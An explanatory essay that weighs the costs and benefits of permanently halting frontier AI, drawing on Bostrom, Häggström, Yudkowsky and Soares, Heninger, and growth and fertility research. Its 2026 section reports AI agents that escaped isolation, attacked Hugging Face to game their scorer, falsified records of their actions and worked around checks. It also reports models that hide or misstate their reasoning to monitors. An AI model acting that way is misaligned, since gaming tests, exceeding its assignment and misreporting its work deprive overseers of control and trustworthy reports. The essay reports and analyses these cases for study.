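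Even a little concern for later generations makes the best wait much longer. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In the model, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and existing people would gain an average of 774 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to about 16% and still give them an average of almost 700 more years.

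The 97% figure is the level of risk at which average remaining life stops rising, which does not make it an acceptable risk. Bostrom remarks that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, though the simple model rates that bet as neutral. To allow for this, he uses a standard formula in which extra years matter less the more of them a person already has, and he takes the strength of this effect from research in health economics. Applied to the choice between 40 years and 1,400, the formula lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

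The problem is clearer if we read x as the expected share of humanity that dies rather than the chance that everyone does, which a footnote in the paper allows. A plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then be about as good as never launching, and a plan that killed 90% would be much better. Almost everyone would find such a plan monstrous. Yet to anyone who cares about posterity, the plan that kills 90% is better than a 90% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. When a reader raised this, Bostrom replied that the model was never meant to show which risks are acceptable, and that going out and killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. He also pointed out that the plan would leave some people with vastly more than others. These are good moral reasons to distinguish the two cases, but the life-expectancy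 calculation leaves them out, so it can't settle whether to launch.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis treats people as if they wanted only a long and pleasant life for themselves. He suggests that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they wouldn't name 95%, 20% or even 1%. They would find the question absurd. Bostrom argues that people's concern for each other roughly cancels out, since the young want their grandparents to live long enough to benefit and grandparents want the young to be safe. But this argument covers only concern among the living, so it doesn't offset Häggström's concern for people not yet born.

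Häggström also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't mention consent in his paper. Requiring consent would amount to a conditional halt, much like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, and wouldn't justify a permanent halt that a majority wanted to end.

Häggström's angriest charge is that Bostrom's paper uses a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will come away thinking they should rush, while Bostrom can say he only calculated what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state that his analysis supports no particular policy, but he ends with a slogan about going fast, which readers can understandably take as advice.

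The remaining objection is to the model's factual assumptions that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation and that nothing else will. Doubting the first assumption matters less than one might expect. If there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch extends anyone's life, and otherwise people still have their 40 years, the average after success is 176 years and the threshold is still 77%. Doubting the second matters more, because a one-in-three chance of getting the same medicine without superintelligence raises existing people's average without it to about 490 years, which lowers the threshold from 97% to 65%.

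Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for safer AI than they would now lose by waiting ten. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. If a halt left existing models in use, medical researchers could still use them, so the chance of a breakthrough isn't negligible.

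### Whether the present human condition is worth keeping

Some people reject the idea that they are missing out on a longer life or a larger civilisation. They would be content if, for ten thousand years or more, humans went on being born, ageing and dying within about a century, without superintelligence or radical life extension.

Bostrom discusses a related view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is bad but further years add little. On this view, most of the benefit of rejuvenation disappears. A risky launch also becomes much worse for the young, who have not yet had those seventy years, and the best time to launch moves significantly later.

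He thinks the view confuses old age with the problems that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and declining abilities. He argues that someone restored to health, with friends and family around them, would have the same reasons to go on living at 75 as at 30. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If sick people that old value their remaining time so highly, it doesn't seem that people have had enough of life by seventy. However, the study is about months of life, so it is weak evidence about whether people want to live for centuries.

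Contentment with an ordinary lifespan is a stronger reply to the argument about existing people than to the argument about the long run. A longtermist can grant that seventy years is a full life and still want there to be vastly more full lives. To reject this view, a defender of the present condition has to deny that it is a loss when possible people never exist. Many people do deny this, and they can still regard extinction as a catastrophe because it would kill everyone alive and end families, languages and projects that people want to continue.

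But they need the present condition to last. Alexander's guesses fit a constant 0.5% chance per year of a civilisation-ending catastrophe. At that rate, a world that people were happy to keep as it is would have only an even chance of surviving the next 140 years.

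## The view that a halt is worth its cost

Supporters of a halt make two separate arguments. Some think AI is so likely to kill everyone that almost any amount of stagnation would be better. Others think a halt is unlikely to cause stagnation, because regulators have held back several technologies before and the rest of society carried on. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous will reject the first argument but may still accept the second.

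### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone makes a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They start from how companies make AI. Programmers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well in training, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the finished model will pursue.

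Supporters of a halt don't expect an advanced AI to pursue what its makers wanted. Natural selection gave humans a liking for sugar and sex because those tastes led our ancestors to leave more descendants. Humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy the same tastes without that effect. In the same way, an AI could behave well throughout training and then pursue something quite different once it has more options.

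Training on hard tasks also rewards persistence, since a model that stops trying at the first obstacle scores badly. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and without people who might interfere. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take what humanity needs to live, even if it had no ill will toward people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win any conflict, even though we can't predict how, just as a chess novice can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play.

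Engineers usually get new technologies to work by fixing what goes wrong in early versions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't be possible with superintelligence. Researchers can practise on weaker AIs, but the first real test comes when an AI is able to overpower humanity, and if it fails, nobody will be left to fix the mistake.

If they are right, a halt gives up very little, because a superintelligence that kills everyone can't rescue civilisation from decline or cure ageing. Even if Alexander was right in 2023 that a world without AI has a better than even chance of ruin or steep decline within a century, that risk would be preferable to near-certain death much sooner.

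However, being 99% sure of disaster doesn't justify a permanent halt on every view of what matters. If only people now alive count, someone that sure should prefer a permanent halt, because 99% exceeds Bostrom's 97% threshold. But a longtermist who thinks a halted world would achieve a billionth of what is possible should still launch frontier AI at a 99% risk of disaster, if the only alternative is never launching it. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this conclusion because they want the halt to end eventually.

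Many researchers reject at least one step of the argument. Unlike natural selection, developers can inspect, test and retrain what they have made. If AI improves gradually, developers may learn enough from the failures of weaker systems to make stronger ones safe, and may be able to use the weaker systems to help do so. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

### Evidence from 2026

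In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI.

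Faults in the test left many of the agents with impossible tasks. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined it to help the others cheat. Some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of an agent's actions, all of them small tests.

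Within four hours, the agents found a general way to fake success. They hesitated to use it because they thought the scorer would check how they had got the answer. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce aims its designers never intended. OpenAI wanted agents that were good at finding software flaws, and the ones it trained went to extraordinary lengths for a score. This behaviour is much weaker evidence that AI will try to seize power. In a separate summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The worst example he describes is a malicious code contribution with a misleading description. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances, whether such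 incidents formed a wider pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios. That looks like the ordinary process of learning from failure that critics of Yudkowsky and Soares expect to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this process worked only because the agents were too weak to stop anyone from investigating them.

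In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

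People who want a halt can reasonably cite this review, even though it found the risk low, because a model's weakness protects people only until somebody trains a stronger one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale. It argues that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice, but calls safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models may already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, in which case stronger models could arrive sooner.

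None of this shows how dangerous the stronger models will be. The misalignment review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but training may only have taught the models to pass the tests. This makes it hard to trust a company's claim that the risk is low, and equally hard to check a prediction that everyone will die.

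In November, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models apparently hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and many existing safety methods would then stop working.

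These people know the models better than outsiders, but those who speak to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Mills says some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A model can also be unsafe to release because of dangers well short of human extinction, such as its skill at hacking. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

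Even very worried insiders often fall well short of Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in comments published by Axios that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. If the risk is 10% or 20%, whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on its cost.

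### Nuclear power as a precedent

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that the cost would be modest. His post, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, replies to Alexander and others who had predicted disaster or tyranny if governments stopped AI for good. He asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. Nuclear power was expected to be the energy source of the future, so that person might have guessed that the reason was a war, an economic collapse or a police state.

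In fact, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then three years old, kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical. Heninger accepts that this probably slowed American growth. But other industries kept innovating, and output per person roughly doubled over those 45 years. Similarly, if regulation stifles AI, he expects people to keep making progress elsewhere and their children to be somewhat better off than they were.

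Utilities did finish many reactors they had begun by 1978, and existing plants still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. This makes the comparison with AI closer, since the halt that matters most here would also leave existing models running. Besides regulation, the causes of the nuclear slowdown included slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected and high interest rates, which made expensive projects harder to finance.

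The American halt in reactor building also wasn't worldwide. France built most of its reactors after 1978, and China is still building them. Heninger replies that American regulation seems to have held back nuclear research everywhere, because countries that still build plants use designs from before 1970. The basic type of reactor does date from before then, but engineers have improved it considerably. Growth figures also leave out the people killed by air pollution when power companies burned more coal and gas in place of the missing reactors.

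### Weapons, embryos, the climate and vaccines

Heninger lists about ten other technologies that people have resisted or neglected. Biological weapons are one of the clearest cases. An international convention has banned them since 1975, and no country openly has a programme to make them. But Heninger acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept developing them. The convention had no inspectors, so an AI treaty that included them could be better at detecting violations. It would also require a larger sacrifice. The nuclear powers could give up biological weapons fairly easily because they already had a more reliable deterrent, whereas governments and companies badly want stronger AI.

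Geneticists have mostly refrained from modifying human embryos to make babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a court sent him to prison. Heninger counts this as successful restraint, and it does show that a ban can last after someone violates it. But He's violation affected only a few children, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could kill everyone.

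The example of human genetic modification also weakens their plan to end the halt with the help of people made smarter by biotechnology. If governments can prevent genetic enhancement for decades, those people may never be born, so anyone who cites the example as a precedent for a lasting ban on AI should be less confident in this way of ending it.

Opposition from scientists and activists has held back geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, with hardly any action from regulators. Heninger notes that it isn't explicitly illegal. Scientists have studied it with computer models for decades, so Heninger overstates the effect of the opposition in saying that it has prevented even research. But it did help stop outdoor experiments, including a balloon flight that Harvard researchers had planned for Sweden in 2021. So disapproval can sometimes hold back a technology without a police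 state, at least when few companies expect to get rich from it.

Heninger uses vaccines to answer the worry that research would move to countries with looser rules. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but he says theirs worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West. His claim is fair for the main Chinese vaccines. The Russian vaccine had a reported efficacy above 90%, although outside scientists questioned the data. Western regulators had also only delayed vaccines, so Western scientists could still compete.

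He thinks research clusters of this kind are hard to move. Innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules seldom have all of them. He also argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because nobody can copy a design that doesn't exist. Both points favour a ban on new frontier models over a ban on existing ones. But China already has companies capable of training models such as DeepSeek-R1, so a halt would depend on China's agreement much more than American nuclear regulation did.

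Heninger picked these cases because people had held the technologies back, so they can't be used to estimate how often attempts at restraint succeed. He acknowledges that most technologies escape bans and that effective bans take a concerted effort. But his examples are enough to refute the claim that a society can't stop developing one frightening technology without falling apart.

### Whether the other dangers add up to 50%

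Heninger agrees with Alexander that biosecurity, economic growth, freedom and falling birth rates deserve attention. But he thinks none of these problems has close to a 50% chance of causing death or dystopia in the next century. He also thinks that accepting a 20% risk of extinction from AI, which is Alexander's own estimate, would be a bad trade-off for avoiding them.

He gives no estimates of his own, and the reasoning has a gap. Alexander's figure covers all the dangers together, and the combined chance can be high even when each danger's chance is low. Five independent dangers with a 13% chance each would give a combined chance of 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. In Alexander's 2026 guesses, the three dangers have a 16% chance each over a century but a 40% chance together.

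Heninger's conclusion follows only if the combined danger is small or consists mostly of setbacks from which people could recover. The second condition is quite plausible for the social trends, since a country in Venezuela's condition could still recover, but less so for engineered pandemics. Heninger's historical cases don't help much with this, because they show only that banning a technology didn't cause a disaster, not how likely a disaster is from other causes.

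### Fifty years or a thousand

Most of Heninger's evidence concerns technologies that people held back for about 50 years. He thinks it is useful for predicting a halt of 100 years, but admits that it is much less useful for predicting one of 1,000. Barnett had made the related point that existing institutions might stop AI for 50 years by gradually tightening regulation, but would need something more dramatic to stop it for 1,000.

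Heninger doubts that a global police state would do better. On his account, an institution lasts if it survives a generation and then persuades the next one to keep it. A regime won't last once even its own elite has stopped believing in it, however many police it has. This seems right, but it makes a very long ban look unlikely. If each generation lasts 25 years and has a 95% chance of keeping the ban, the ban has an 81% chance of surviving a century but only a 13% chance of surviving a thousand years.

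A ban that lapses after a century would avoid most of the loss that longtermists fear, provided civilisation survives to resume development. However, the danger from AI would return once the ban ended. The precedents therefore support a long pause more than a permanent halt, and the benefit of a pause depends on what people achieve during it.

Holding back AI for even 50 years might be harder than holding back nuclear power. Heninger acknowledges that researchers can work remotely and that anyone can copy a finished model. But he points out that governments can still prosecute researchers where they live, and that at several stages of making AI chips, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. If training methods improved enough, people could train models without large numbers of those chips, but he expects progress on these methods to slow dramatically once money and talent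 leave the field.

That last expectation was more reasonable in 2023. If existing models stay in use, people could use them to look for better training methods, even after most human researchers have moved on. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models may have passed a warning threshold for automated research makes this a serious possibility. A halt might therefore have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would raise its cost.

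### Whether AI is like nuclear power

The main objection to Heninger is that AI may drive most future growth, as Barnett and others expect, whereas nuclear power never did. Coal and gas plants could make the same electricity, so the missing reactors barely affected the industries that drove growth after 1978. AI can increasingly do research, and research contributes to growth in every industry. If a halt removed the main source of new ideas, progress elsewhere might slow too.

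Heninger answers that people in the San Francisco Bay Area underestimate technologies other than software because software dominates their local economy, just as someone in Detroit in 1950 might have underestimated everything except cars. The alternatives that excite him most include fusion and space settlement. He also argues that policymakers don't know whether powerful AI would bring enormous economic gains. They have only heard people claim that it would, and people promoting other technologies make similar claims.

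The second answer helps explain why governments might agree to a ban, but if the promised gains are real, people would lose them whether or not politicians believed in them. The answer is also out of date. Mills reports that an unreleased version of Claude has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some policymakers evidently believe the promises now, since the US Treasury secretary has said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

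The first answer is better, because people often overrate whatever industry they work in. But Bell Labs, which is on Heninger's own list, counts against it. Between 1945 and 1980, researchers there invented the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system. After American antitrust authorities broke up its parent company in the 1980s, that research community fragmented, and Heninger thinks it plausible that some technologies never appeared as a result. Nobody can say which ones, so accounts of the years since don't record them as losses. Frontier AI is more like Bell Labs than like a power station, and after a halt, the fusion and space programmes that Heninger hopes for would have to do without the inventions it might have supplied.

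## Whether growth would end without frontier AI

Heninger's expectation that other industries would keep innovating depends on where growth comes from. A country can raise income per person for a while by giving each worker more machinery or schooling. But these gains run out, because a second computer helps an accountant less than the first did and people can spend only so many years in school. Ideas are different because any number of people can use the same one at once. Once someone works out how to make a vaccine, the recipe works as well for eight billion people as for one. Income per person can therefore keep rising as long as people keep finding new ideas.

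Until recently, every new idea came from a person, so the pace of progress depended on how many people were looking for ideas and how much each of them found. Poor countries can also grow by adopting methods from elsewhere, but the technological frontier, the best methods in use anywhere, advances only when somebody invents something. A permanent halt would leave invention to people and the AI models they already have.

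### Why each researcher finds less

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much progress each researcher produces by dividing a product's yearly percentage improvement by the number of researchers trying to improve it. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so that rising salaries don't count as extra research.

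Computer chips are a well-known example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity in chips has therefore fallen by almost 7% a year.

Farming shows much the same pattern. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Over about the same period, research on better corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold by the narrowest measure, and research productivity across the four crops fell by about 5% a year. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from cancer with the number of published clinical trials. They found more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985, and just over one in 2006. This ratio had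 risen in the decade before 1985.

American research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed, so research productivity across the economy has fallen about 41-fold. If new fields were making up for old ones that are exhausted, research productivity should have held up better in the economy as a whole than in individual fields, but it hasn't.

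Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a different objection, questioning the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for chips. Measured by transistors added to a chip per year, each researcher is now over 100,000 times as productive as in 1971. But the objection doesn't undermine the forecast of slower growth, because that forecast is about percentage growth. If it takes ever more researchers to raise income by 1%, growth slows once the number of researchers stops rising.

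### What happens when the population shrinks

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what follows if the number of people falls as well. His answer comes from a short calculation. Let A be total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and let N be the number of people. In a simplified version of his model, productivity grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = α · N · A^(−β)

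Here α measures how good people are at finding ideas, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, the same number of people could raise productivity by the same percentage every year forever. Jones takes a β of about 3 from the case studies in his work with Bloom, which means that after productivity doubles, raising it another 1% takes about eight times as much research as it did before. To keep productivity growing at 1% a year, research must then grow by about 3% a year.

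Suppose the population shrinks at a constant rate η, so that N = N₀ · e^(−ηt) after t years. Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by A^β and adding up over time gives

A^β − A₀^β = β · α · N₀ · (1 − e^(−ηt))/η

Today's growth rate, g₀, is α · N₀ · A₀^(−β). Dividing through by A₀^β therefore gives

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (β · g₀/η) · (1 − e^(−ηt))

As the years pass, e^(−ηt) shrinks towards zero, and productivity approaches a ceiling of

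(1 + β · g₀/η)^(1/β) times its present level.

If productivity grows by 1% a year today, the population falls by 1% a year and β is 3, productivity can reach at most (1 + 3)^(1/3), or about 1.59, times its current level. It rises by another 59% in total and then effectively stops. A population shrinking by 1% a year will only ever do as much research as today's population would do in 100 years. If ideas keep getting harder to find, that much research can produce only a limited amount of progress.

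The table varies the rate of population decline and keeps g₀ at 1% and β at 3.

| Population falls each year by | Rise in productivity after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Eventual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (constant) | 36% | 59% | 91% | no limit |
| 0.5% | 33% | 50% | 69% | 91% |
| 1% | 30% | 43% | 53% | 59% |
| 2% | 25% | 32% | 35% | 36% |

With a constant population, growth slows but never stops. Over fifty years it totals 36%, only slightly more than the 30% reached if the population falls by 1% a year. Growth that stayed at 1% a year would have totaled 65%, so most of the shortfall in the first half-century comes from ideas becoming harder to find, and little comes from population decline.

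Alexander guessed that science would be ten times slower after a century without more researchers. In the model, growth is four times slower after a hundred years with a constant population, and about eight times slower with a population falling by 1% a year. He was right that harder problems account for most of the slowdown.

Jones's full model, which allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, gives an eventual rise of 60–90%, and he estimates that getting halfway there would take 85 to 133 years. Those times fit his formula if the population falls by 0.5% a year. If it falls by 1% a year, the formula gives about 49 to 73 years. If ideas aren't getting harder to find at all (β = 0), the eventual rise is about 170%, which would make the world much richer, but progress would still end.

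Jones also considers whether something other than research could keep incomes rising. As a population shrinks, there are more machines and buildings per person, but these wear out at 3–5% a year or faster, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%, so the extra doesn't build up. Better education could make up for fewer researchers only if every generation gained more than the last from the same sixteen years in school, and he knows of no evidence for that.

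Jones thinks people have fewer children than would be best for everyone, because parents don't count the benefit to strangers of ideas their children might have. He finds that a government could correct this by supporting families, and that if it starts early enough, the population and the economy can both grow indefinitely. If it waits too long, so few new ideas are arriving that extra children no longer add much to progress, and the best policy is to let the population keep declining.

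### How fast the population may fall

In rich countries, a population stays steady when the total fertility rate, the average number of children per woman at current birth rates, is about 2.1. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts the world's rate at 2.24, down from 5 in 1950, and projects that it will drop below 2.1 around 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement already. They put the worldwide replacement rate nearer 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

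Populations keep growing for some decades after fertility drops below replacement, because many people are still young enough to have children. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, then a decline that starts slowly and speeds up.

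Much of the gap comes from what each side expects of countries where fertility is already low. The UN projects a partial recovery in many of them, but Fernández-Villaverde, quoted in AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, says the assumed rebound "does not make a lot of sense". Recent birth counts support his view. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) also gives his view some support. It compares the UN's projections with those of a neural network for 44 populations that had fewer than 1.5 births per woman in 2023. The UN projects that nine of them will be back above 1.5 by 2038, while the network projects that none will.

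Fertility rates in parts of Asia are far below 1.5. Singapore's fell to 0.87 in 2025, and South Korea's is around 0.8 even after two years of increases. The fall has also spread well beyond rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separated a worldwide trend from local ones in 236 countries and found that 219 of the local trends are downward and none is levelling off, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They found that income, housing costs and the other usual explanations don't fit the pattern, and suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

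The best evidence that low fertility will last comes from *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), in which the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears look at how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. Yearly birth rates can mislead because a baby bonus can persuade couples to have a child sooner without having more children overall, which raises the yearly rate for a while and then lowers it. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes their central finding that lifetime fertility has fallen below 1.9 children per woman in 24 countries and has not returned to 2.1 in any of them. Even in Romania, where the government banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, yearly births jumped briefly but lifetime fertility didn't change.

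In the world's 115 richest countries, fertility averages 1.5 children per woman. At that rate each generation is about a quarter smaller than the one before, and with thirty years between generations the population eventually falls by about 1% a year. Jones's worked case is therefore roughly what would happen if the whole world settled at the present birth rate of rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect lower rates in some regions, near 1 in East Asia and around 1.2 in Latin America, according to their conclusions as reposted in Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026). At 1.2, a population would shrink by about 1.7% a year.

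In their 2025 book, *After the Spike*, Geruso and Spears argue more broadly that a world with fewer people would have fewer discoverers and fewer customers to share the cost of developing new things, and that depopulation would come far too late to help with climate change. They would like the population to level off, but oppose any coercion. The spike in the title is the shape of world population on a long chart, which climbs from under a billion to its peak within three centuries and could fall as quickly. One of their projections, reproduced by asator in *Immer weniger Babies*, has annual births falling from 146 million in 2012 to 16 million in 2300, an average decline of about 0.8% a year.

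The evidence is convincing for the next few generations but much weaker for 2300, because reliable contraception is less than a century old and we can't predict what people will want in three hundred years from a few decades of data on 24 countries.

### How much regulation slows growth

Alexander and Heninger both say regulation could slow a civilisation down, but they disagree about how much. Regulation's effect on long-run growth depends on whether it reduces output or invention. A rule that makes building sites 5% less productive reduces what they build each year by 5%, but growth continues from the lower level. In the worked case, a rule that halved what researchers discover would lower the eventual rise in productivity from 59% to 36%.

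Drug development shows the clearest decline in invention. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. The causes they propose include cautious regulators and the need for a new drug to be better than the good, cheap ones already on sale.

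A comparison of two countries separates these causes better. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs worked. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas, 1978) found that the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had no such law at first. This suggests that the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, on top of a larger decline in productivity that would have happened without them. Some of the lost drugs would have been useless, so the harm to patients was smaller than the number of lost drugs implies.

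In construction, the loss of output is easier to see. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the US Construction Sector* (Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, 2023) found that the value added by each American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the problem to land-use rules. The rules keep projects small, so building firms stay small too and have little reason to invest in better methods. Patenting in construction also stagnated while it grew in other industries, so some invention was probably lost. But other things changed after 1970, and it's hard to say how much of the loss the rules caused.

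The evidence that regulation made American nuclear plants more expensive is mixed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) traced over half of the rise in costs from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. But regulation can also add to the soft costs, for example when regulators add a requirement halfway through construction, so its total share is uncertain. Most of the loss was in nuclear output, because utilities built coal and gas plants instead. Engineers also lost the chance to improve reactors by building them, but nobody has a good measure of what they would have learned.

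Estimates of how much regulation reduces innovation and growth across the economy vary widely. French firms face extra labour rules once they have 50 employees, and *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) finds that firms just below that threshold innovate noticeably less. It estimates that the rules lower innovation in France by about 5%, with nearly all of the loss in minor improvements. *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020) estimates that the build-up of federal rules since 1980 has cut American growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. That would be a huge effect, but the estimate rests on counting words such as "shall" and "must" in the federal code and feeding the counts into a model of the economy. The French study deserves more trust because it compares similar firms on either side of a legal threshold, though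 it covers only one set of rules.

None of these studies suggests that regulation alone would end growth. Regulation could considerably worsen a slowdown from other causes, especially where it raises the cost of research, but governments can repeal it.

### What could keep research going

Jones's calculation assumes that a constant share of people do research, but this share could rise a great deal. UNESCO counted about 1,400 full-time researchers per million people worldwide in 2018 and about 8,000 per million in South Korea. If the whole world reached South Korea's level, it would have nearly six times as many researchers. Even if the population then fell by 1% a year, the number of researchers would stay above today's for more than 170 years.

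Much of the missing talent is in poor countries. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* describes Jones's interest in "new Einsteins", gifted people whom the world has missed because China and India were poor and women faced barriers to becoming inventors. Rich countries also waste talent. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families.

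This is the strongest reply to Jones, but it would sustain growth only temporarily. With β at 3 and the population shrinking by 1% a year, keeping productivity growth at 1% requires the share of people in research to rise by about 4% a year. A sixfold increase in that share would sustain this growth for about 45 years. Rich countries have long relied on similar sources of growth. For Our Posterity cites an estimate that 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. In Jones's account of American growth, these include longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

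A second reply is that countries with shrinking populations do well enough now. Turner (2025) argues in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* that low fertility doesn't necessarily lead to stagnation and that persistently high fertility often holds back investment in education. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois go further and argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable (IIASA, *Is low fertility really an economic threat?*). In Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust*, interviewer Pieter Garicano points out that South Korea has lost about two million working-age people in six years while its output has kept growing strongly. Fernández-Villaverde answers that the country is doing much worse than it used to.

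Both can be right, because South Korea can use ideas from everywhere. Jones notes that a country's living standards depend in the long run on the total population of the countries that produce ideas. The good record of shrinking countries so far is therefore reassuring about the next few decades, but it is weak evidence about a world in which every country is shrinking.

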